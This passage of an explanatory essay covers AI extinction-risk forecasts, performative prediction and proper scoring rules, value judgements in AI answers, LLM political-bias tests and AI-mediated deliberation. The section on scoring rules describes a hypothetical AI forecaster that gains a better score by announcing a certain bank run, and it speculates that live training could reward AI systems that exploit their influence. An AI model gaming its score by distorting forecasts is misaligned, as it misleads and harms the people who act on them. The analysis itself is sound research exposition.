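Defenders of these forecasts reply that words such as "negligible" are worse than numbers because they can mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Numbers also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The same person also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out a whole country, and says that such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one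 in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. They call a set of probabilities coherent if it contains no contradictions. The classic argument for coherence is that a person whose probabilities conflict would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end, but the contradiction exists whether or not anyone bets. Coherence is a useful check but a weak one, because a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and another who puts it at one in a million can both be coherent.

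Another reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging the risk. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as if the risk were too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast such risks.

The point is fair, but a decision implies only a range of probabilities, and that range depends on what the government values. A government might, for instance, refuse on principle to restrict people's freedom for reasons many of them reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. The same reader asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

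Both sides want forecasters to disclose their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' explanations but find the explanations unimpressive. Some participants imagined an AI system cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and others thought AI would leave people alone and look for resources in space. Hadshar and the institute list a more practical doubt, that millions of people live in remote places and killing them would bring an AI system little benefit. Readers can judge whether arguments like these deserve any weight, even though they could not check a figure like 0.38% without the reasoning behind it.

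### Scoring the steps before extinction

Researchers can also score some of the events that would have to come before extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar and the institute include for comparison, divided the risk by 2070 into steps:

- a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of advanced planning, at an affordable cost;
- an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build and use them;
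- a 40% chance that systems which do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build;
- a 65% chance that some systems will then seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.

Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened, so multiplying them gives about a 14% chance that an AI system causes a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 5%, because such damage might not lead to one. People could check whether affordable systems exist and whether one has caused that much damage, but they could not compare forecasts after an existential catastrophe.

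Much of the disagreement concerns the later steps. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts, compared with 0.225% and 2% in the same survey group without that assumption. Agreement about when general AI will arrive would therefore have reduced the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold.

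Like other early indicators, the tournament's questions for 2030 can help only where the two groups expect different results. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, also makes this point. Both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so that question will be uninformative.

A better question is whether Nick Bostrom, who has written widely on the dangers of AI, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to one. Even a yes would mainly be evidence about how soon general AI arrives, and the groups would still disagree about what happens afterwards.

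## Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules assume that a forecast has no effect on the event it describes. Forecasts of extinction might affect the outcome, because a government that believed a high estimate could take precautions that lowered the risk. Forecasts about markets, elections and epidemics can do so more directly, since the people whose behaviour they describe can react to them.

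The best-known example comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their money, which alarms others, and the bank fails within two days. Anyone who had predicted the failure could cite it as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on predictions of its return.

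In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which people now usually call a self-defeating prophecy. For example, a warning of a flu epidemic may persuade so many people to get vaccinated that the epidemic never comes.

### Correct forecasts as fixed points

A performative forecast is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it is about. To be correct, it has to match the probability that exists after people have reacted to it. If stating the probability F gives the event a probability of f(F), the forecast is correct when

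f(F) = F

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of f. Forecasts of quantities can have fixed points too. Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, but that each published point above 50% makes 0.2% of voters switch to the other side. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 58%, whereas a published forecast of 58.3% will be correct.

Two 1954 papers examined whether a correct public forecast must exist. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied forecasts of a commodity's price, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied the effect of polls on elections. As Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), both showed that a correct forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps. When the outcome is a probability,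 the curve f(F) cannot start below 0 or finish above 1, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal line f(F) = F somewhere, and the forecast is correct at that point.

This proves that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that finding it requires knowing exactly how people react, including how many of them will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters reacted to the poll, the correct figure would be 59.1% instead of 58.3%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in economies that are otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

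There may also be no correct forecast when people act only if the forecast passes a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. If the forecast is 50% or lower, officials do nothing and many people are certain to be infected. If it is higher, officials act and the probability falls to zero, so every possible forecast is wrong.

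The difficulty arises because the officials' response changes abruptly when the forecast crosses one half. If they instead acted with a probability equal to the forecast, F, the chance of many infections would be 1 − F, and a forecast of 50% would be correct. But the officials would then have only a 50% chance of acting to protect people.

There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers' reactions make the true probability

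f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, a forecast that starts at 55% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% will climb to 90%. Accuracy gives no reason to choose between the 10% and 90% forecasts, but the depositors would certainly prefer one to the other.

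### Why an honest forecast can get a worse score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5F after a forecast of F. The only correct forecast is 0.4, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. A forecaster who says 0 instead lowers the event's probability to 0.2 and gets an expected score of 0.20, the best possible, even though the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points.

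This follows from the formula given earlier for the expected Brier score, (F − q)² + q(1 − q), where F is the forecast and q is the event's true probability. The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the event's unpredictability. Here the forecaster can also reduce the second term, by making the event less likely.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Error term | Unpredictability term | Expected Brier score |
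|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The log score discourages a forecast of zero, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens. But the best forecast under it is still dishonest, since a forecast of about 18% gives the event a probability of 29%.

In the newspaper example, the incentive is more dangerous. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 100% raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054, the best possible. A system that optimized only its score would therefore announce that a run was certain.

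Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for some patterns of reactions, every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best score to an incorrect forecast, even when exactly one correct forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a version of the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast differed from the probabilities it produced by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The reactions were artificial, so this figure is not an estimate of the error in a real election or market.

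A specially designed scoring rule can partly fix this problem when there are only two outcomes and someone can set a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them. The rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, but the rewards have to vary enormously. Under the rule Oesterheld and colleagues describe, a small error might cost a forecaster millions of dollars near 67% but only a few cents near 50%. They also proved that no scoring rule can guarantee such closeness when there are three or more outcomes.

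It may work better to grade several forecasters against one another, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes, so that one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains nothing by making an event more predictable, because that helps the rivals just as much. Another option is to grade only the error term, which would make 0.4 the best forecast in the table again. Boeken and colleagues show how to get an unbiased estimate of this term from repeated outcomes, but the method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a presidential election provides only one.

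### A separate forecast for each response

The officials with the threshold at one half could ask for two forecasts, one assuming that they impose distancing and one assuming that they do not. In that example, the correct answers are 0% with distancing and 100% without it. These probabilities stay the same whichever forecasts the officials receive, so correct forecasts are possible again. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures separately for several scenarios of future pollution.

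This remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of many infections without official distancing. If people read it and stay home out of fear, the chance may be only 50% even without official distancing. The forecaster would have to name the public's response as well as the government's. Boeken and colleagues also require that no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. The mask mandates discussed earlier violate this condition, because the severity of the wave affects both the government's decision and the number of deaths.

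Even when a correct answer exists, ordinary scoring may not reward it. A forecaster can influence what officials do, as in the decision markets described earlier, and can sometimes get a better score by misstating the probability being scored. Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance if schools stay open and a 10% chance if they close, but officials will close them only if they hear that the risk after closure is 5% or less. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 10%, the schools stay open and the 50% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster reports 5% instead of 10%, the schools close and the expected score is 0.0925.

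Boeken and colleagues generalised this into an impossibility theorem. Unless someone restricts how officials may react, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes between forecasts can guarantee that the correct one gets the best score. The theorem covers every possible reaction, however strange, so scoring may still work in some real cases.

If officials always choose the option that looks best according to the forecasts, one solution is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be too small to make a worse option worth recommending, so officials need to know the minimum difference in value between the options. They also have to agree on what "well" means, which in the schools example requires deciding how much lost teaching one prevented outbreak is worth.

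### Retraining on a world that has already reacted

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they began to use predictive models for decisions about people. A bank may train a model on past loans and charge higher interest to applicants the model rates as risky. The higher payments cause some of those applicants to default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the subject performative prediction in 2020 and distinguished two goals for a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains both goals in detail.

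Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that the world produces after people start using the model, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced would not change it:

θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

A model is performatively optimal if its average error, measured on the data it produces itself, is the lowest that any model can achieve:

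θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the example where the probability is 0.2 + 0.5F, the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0. "Optimal" here means only that the measured error is lowest, so an optimal model can be dishonest or harmful.

The bank can confirm that a model is stable by collecting data after introducing it, retraining the model on that data and checking whether it changes. Confirming that a model is optimal is harder, because the bank would have to know what would have happened under every other model.

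Repeated retraining often leads to a stable model if the world reacts weakly and smoothly to the forecasts. Starting from 0 in the same example, the forecasts would be 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. In the example with officials who react at one half, the forecasts would never settle. A forecast of 0 would lead to many infections, so the next forecast would be 1. Officials would then prevent the infections, and the forecast would return to 0.

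Later papers focus more on what a developer knows about people's reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much information each method needs about how a model affects later data. They also point out that a model's predictions can fail without anyone manipulating it. If a navigation system recommends a country road after a concert, the drivers who follow its advice can block the road.

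### Accurate forecasts that do harm

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and uses two hospital examples to show that a model's accuracy may not reflect its benefit. In one, a model predicts whether a patient will die. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, and doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment from all of them. If 90 then die, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But if only 60 would have died with treatment, the forecasts led to 30 more deaths.

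The other example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after leaving. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% chance of returning, nurses visit them at home, and only 15 return. The forecasts look badly exaggerated, but if 40 would have returned without the visits, the forecasts were accurate about what would have happened without them and helped prevent 25 returns.

A hospital that kept whichever model had the better record would keep the harmful one and discard the useful one. To avoid this, it would have to estimate what would have happened without the forecasts, which it cannot observe. Policy effects are hard to measure for the same reason.

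Researchers can sometimes estimate it by experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to people at random and comparing what happens to the groups. If a and b are the two groups' chances of the outcome, their formula for the minimum size of each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

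If a favourable prediction raises the chance of the predicted outcome from 45% to 55%, a test with about 190 people per group would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% equally often would take about 19,000 people per group. In simulations, 10,000 people per group were too few to reveal the smallest effects.

Random predictions are also unethical in many of the cases that matter most. No hospital should tell doctors at random that a patient is likely to die. But it could show accurate predictions to randomly chosen doctors and hide them from others, which would measure the effect of having the model without lying to anyone.

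### Elections and epidemics

Election forecasts are among the few public forecasts whose effects researchers have tested experimentally. In *Projecting Confidence*, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) studied the probabilities of victory that American news organisations had begun to publish. These probabilities can make a close race look one-sided. For example, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote has about an 84% chance of winning if the typical forecasting error is two points.

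Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found in one experiment that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain about the result than people who saw the expected vote share, and many confused the two numbers. In another experiment, participants played a game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. They voted less often when the odds more strongly favored one side. In survey data from real elections, people who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report having voted.

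Critics doubt that these results carry over to real elections. A game with small sums of money leaves out party loyalty and the sense that voting is a duty. The survey result is only a correlation, and people with little interest in politics might expect an easy win but stay home for other reasons. The people who read forecasts closely may also be those most determined to vote. The experiments are good evidence that win probabilities can mislead people and discourage voting in some settings, but they do not show that forecasts have changed the winner of an election.

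Even a small effect could change the outcome of a very close race. If a candidate has 50.5% support and the forecast persuades just over 2% of those supporters to stay at home, while nobody else changes their plans, the candidate loses. But voters on both sides may react, and may change whom they support as well as whether they vote. Besco (2016) found in an American survey experiment that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind in the polls. This would help leaders, unlike complacency among their supporters. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose some of it.

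Evidence about epidemic forecasts is weaker, because a government cannot easily withhold a forecast from half of its citizens for comparison. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded. The government imposed a lockdown a week later, and by the end of the summer roughly a tenth of that number had died.

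The lower death toll does not show that the estimate was wrong, because people did not behave as it assumed. It does not show that the estimate saved lives either, because ministers had also seen Italy's hospitals fill up, and many people had started avoiding one another before the lockdown.

Some epidemic forecasters reduce the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project that kept to brief periods in which new public health measures would have little time to affect the results. Such forecasts are easier to score, but they leave out the later months that a government can still influence.

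### One AI forecast for millions of people

A forecast that few people see can hardly affect a national outcome, but wider use of the same AI system could make its forecasts performative. Suppose the 0.5 in the formula 0.2 + 0.5F is proportional to the number of people who see the forecast. With one-fiftieth of the audience, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.01F. The forecast with the best Brier score is then about 19.9% and the true probability is 20.2%, an error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the larger audience.

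A shared system also makes people's mistakes more alike. Suppose 2,000 drivers leave a concert and a country road can carry 500 of them quickly. The road stays clear if four navigation services each advise a quarter of the drivers and only one recommends it, but it jams if every driver uses that service. Similarly, if many savers asked one AI system whether their bank was safe, an incorrect warning could start a run, whereas the same warning to a few savers might only have lost the bank their business.

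These calculations show what could happen under simple assumptions. Fybish and Susnjak's review describes "performative power", a company's ability to change people's behaviour through its predictions. But nobody seems to have measured how much the forecasts of a widely used language model affect a national election, a bank run or an epidemic. Users may ignore the forecasts, consult other sources or get different answers because they word their questions differently.

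The idea that AI systems would learn to exploit their influence is also conjecture. Training on old questions gives a system no direct reward for doing so, because it cannot influence events that have already happened. A developer who trained a system on live questions while millions of people acted on its answers would create the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. The system would not need to intend harm, because training would favour the forecasts that scored well.

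The effect would become harder to measure as the audience grew, because there would be fewer people who had not seen the forecast. A company could withhold its forecasts from randomly chosen towns and compare voter turnout there with turnout elsewhere. This would hardly work for a bank run, since depositors who saw the warning would probably call those who had not.

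## Value judgements without an agreed standard

When a forecast starts a bank run, people can still observe whether the bank fails. But observation can't settle whether the government should then repay the depositors with public money. Even if economists agreed on what a rescue would cost and whom it would help, people could still disagree about whether taxpayers owed the depositors anything.

### From "is" to "ought"

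In 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Even if a rescue would protect 30,000 households, it does not follow that the government ought to carry it out. That conclusion also needs a premise about what ought to be done, such as "governments ought to protect people from losses they could not foresee".

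Some philosophers have looked for exceptions to the rule that facts alone cannot show what ought to be done. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics reply that this follows only if people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, his exception would support a bank rescue only if the government had promised to insure deposits. An AI system that recommends a rescue has therefore relied on a moral premise, whether or not its answer states one.

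Philosophers disagree about whether moral premises can be true. Moral realists think some are, whatever anyone believes about them. Constructivists think the true ones are those that people would accept under a suitable procedure. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths to discover. Some think moral statements express attitudes, and others think they are all false.

Realism implies that the question about the depositors has a right answer, but it doesn't provide a way to check one. Supporters and opponents of a rescue would both appeal to their considered judgement about similar cases, and a mistaken judgement can feel as convincing as a correct one. Realists can reply that mathematics doesn't rest on observation either, and that nearly everyone now condemns slavery, which people once disagreed about. But mathematicians accept the same rules of proof, while the two sides in the argument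 about the bank have no procedure that both would trust to show which of them is wrong.

Constructivists offer a procedure, but they disagree about what it should be and what it would produce. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Suppose policy A gives nine people in ten an income of $50,000 and the rest $5,000, while policy B gives everyone $30,000. Rawls thought people would protect the worst position, which favours B. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment and concluded that they would maximise average well-being, which favours A if well-being rises in proportion to income.

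### The cost of being wrong

Values also enter answers that look purely factual, such as an AI system's answer to a town that asks whether a chemical in its water is safe. Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

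A simple formula shows how the costs set the standard. Let p be the probability that the chemical is harmful, C the cost of a false alarm, in which the town removes a harmless chemical, and L the extra loss from leaving a harmful one in place. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it has an expected cost of pL. Removal is better when

p > C / (C + L)

Two honest advisers might agree that p is 20% and that a false alarm would cost $10 million, but disagree about the loss from a missed harm. An adviser who puts that loss at $90 million gets a threshold of 10% and would tell the town to remove the chemical. One who puts it at $30 million gets a threshold of 25% and would tell the town to leave it. If they reported only "unsafe" and "safe", they would seem to disagree about chemistry rather than about how large the loss would be.

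Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same reasoning. He argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences of error. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, so a single decision to accept or reject the batch would be wrong for one of them. The argument applies even more strongly to an AI system that gives the same verdict to thousands of users with different things at stake.

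Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must again decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities to them.

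The philosopher Heather Douglas found that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. If 10 of 50 slides clearly showed cancer and another 10 were borderline, for example, the reported rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Counting too many borderline slides as cancer could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few could leave people exposed. One industry-sponsored re-evaluation helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

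Scientists could report the whole range, but Douglas points out that they often cannot estimate how much an early choice affected the result. Even when they can, they must judge whether the estimate is reliable enough, which is Rudner's point. For Douglas, values may help decide how much evidence to require, but they may not replace it.

Reporting probabilities can remove many value judgements, but not all of them. A report of "20% to 40%, depending on ten borderline slides" is useful to readers with different priorities, while someone who reports only that dioxin is safe has already chosen for them. Advisers may not always be free to give that much detail. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. If a minister wants to hear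 only "likely" or "unlikely", someone has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Value judgements are harder to notice in words such as "poverty", "cruel" and "fair", which describe something and evaluate it at once. Philosophers call these thick terms. Calling a family poor describes its income and also suggests that the family has too little. In many European statistics, the poverty line is 60% of the median income. If every income doubled in real terms, poverty measured this way would stay the same, while poverty measured against a fixed income would fall. An AI system that reports whether a policy reduced poverty has to use one of these measures, and choosing between them means deciding whether falling behind other people matters in itself.

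People also disagree about what "fair" means. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about who should receive donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system considered patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they were expected to gain. Critics asked whether this discriminated against older people and ignored medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula that combined ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years. No amount of computing could have found the fairest formula at the start, because people had not agreed on what fairness required.

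### Testing AI systems for even-handedness

Developers have to grade their models' answers to political questions without waiting for such agreement. Most published tests look for equal treatment of opposing views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A language model grades the responses for five faults:

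- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The five faults do not include factual error, so a response containing an invented crime statistic could still score well. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

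Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Over 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

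This is a reasonable test for an essay on abortion, but it works badly when the evidence is lopsided. A model asked to argue for and against the safety of a well-tested vaccine could lose marks for accurately presenting stronger evidence for one side. Douglas similarly argues that, on questions of value, a middle position can be useful in an unsettled debate, but nobody should look for a midpoint between racism and its rejection. Somebody must therefore decide which questions deserve balance before using the test.

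Anthropic also tested the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On individual pairs of responses, it agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the scores repeatable, but the graders could share a mistake. They also applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely called the issue complex and did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

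### Asking people on both sides

Researchers can ask people who disagree with each other to judge fairness, instead of having a model do it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a study in which 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four of 20 political issues and rated one AI response on each. The questions came from Reddit posts. Participants did not know which model had written a response or whether the model had been instructed to take a side.

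The study defines a neutral response as one with "maximum equal approval". Both sides must approve of it equally, and there must be no alternative that one side likes more and the other likes at least as much. The second condition is needed because both sides might dislike a response equally. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
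|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, no instructions about sides | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, no instructions about sides | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced response came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. Grok's usual responses had nearly equal approval from both sides, but on most issues both sides could have had a response they liked better. The balanced response was less popular on some subjects. It lost 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' approval on moving money from the police to social services, compared with a response that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

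These ratings measure acceptability. The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They argue that any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences in values that nobody can resolve. On a factual question, approval would be a poor guide to the right answer. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness, bias and trust were strongly correlated, so asking raters whether an answer is fair may partly measure whether they like it. Fairness and approval are not identical, though, because average fairness ratings fell by no more than 2% when a response changed from taking a person's side to presenting both sides.

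Developers may also misjudge how other people will see their models. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes another rating study, in which both Democrats and Republicans thought models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest left-leaning slant, although xAI advertises unbiased answers.

### Statements a divided group can accept

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes a group statement for people who disagree. Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members then rank these themselves and criticise the most popular one, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

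In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, and groups were less divided after discussions mediated by AI, but not after unmediated ones. The AI statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, and included the minority's position about equally well.

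Participants' actual rankings show whether the system correctly predicted what they would accept, but not whether the resulting statement is correct. Everyone in a group might endorse a statement about the voting age that relies on a false claim about how often young people vote.

The rule for combining preferences also contains a value judgement. Suppose four members of a group rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 6. A has the higher average, but B is better for the least satisfied member, so choosing between them repeats the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. Tessler and colleagues report that an earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule. The later version used rankings instead, because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel.

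*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a statement that satisfies every participant may not satisfy the public.

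Newer proposals would require even less work from participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and return as the discussion continues. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. People could check a representative by comparing its choices with their own, but each comparison would take up some of the time the representative is meant to save.

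### What people can still check

People who disagree about values can still check the facts an answer relies on. If an AI system recommends repaying a bank's depositors because most of them are pensioners, the bank's records can show whether they are. If they are not, there is one less reason to accept the recommendation, although it could still be right.

They can also change a detail that should not matter and see whether the judgement changes. In a test by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, described by the University of Zurich, four language models wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, then rated them either with no source named or with a stated human or AI author. Across 192,000 assessments, the models showed systematic bias only when they had information about the source. If a text's author is irrelevant, two different ratings of that text cannot both be right. Consistent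 ratings could still all be wrong, and people may disagree about which details are irrelevant. For example, some would treat a bank's depositors and shareholders alike, while others would say that the shareholders had agreed to take the risk.

Finally, users can check whether an answer states its value judgements and whether its recommendation follows from them. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity required at least this much precision about values. If an AI system estimates a 20% chance that the town's chemical is harmful and recommends removing it, the formula implies that it treats a missed harm as more than four times as costly as a false alarm. If the answer gives those costs as $30 million and $10 million, the recommendation does not follow from them. If it gives them as $90 million and $10 million, the recommendation does follow, but a council that considers a missed harm only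 twice as bad as a false alarm can accept the 20% estimate and still leave the chemical in the water.

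## Discount rates and the value of a life in cost-benefit analysis

A council that compares the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed harm is doing a small cost-benefit analysis. In a full one, analysts list everything a project would change, estimate the size of each change, put a price on it and add up the results. The project passes if its benefits are worth more than its costs. Concrete and labour have market prices, but a prevented death does not. Analysts also need a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. The value placed on a prevented death and the discount rate often determine whether a project passes, and nobody can observe the right value of either.

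### The Ramsey rule

At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. At 3%, $1 million in 30 years is worth about $412,000 today. Economists usually justify the rate with a formula based on Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a nation should save.

Suppose that average consumption, the value of what a person uses in a year, is c today and grows at a rate g. After t years it will be c × e^(gt). An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and economists often assume that the good it does is proportional to 1/c^η. If η (eta) is 1, someone with twice as much gets half as much from the dollar, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. A dollar in year t therefore does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as a dollar today. Some economists also count later well-being for less merely because it is later, at a yearly rate δ (delta), which multiplies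 the result by e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), the same as discounting at a constant rate of

r = δ + ηg

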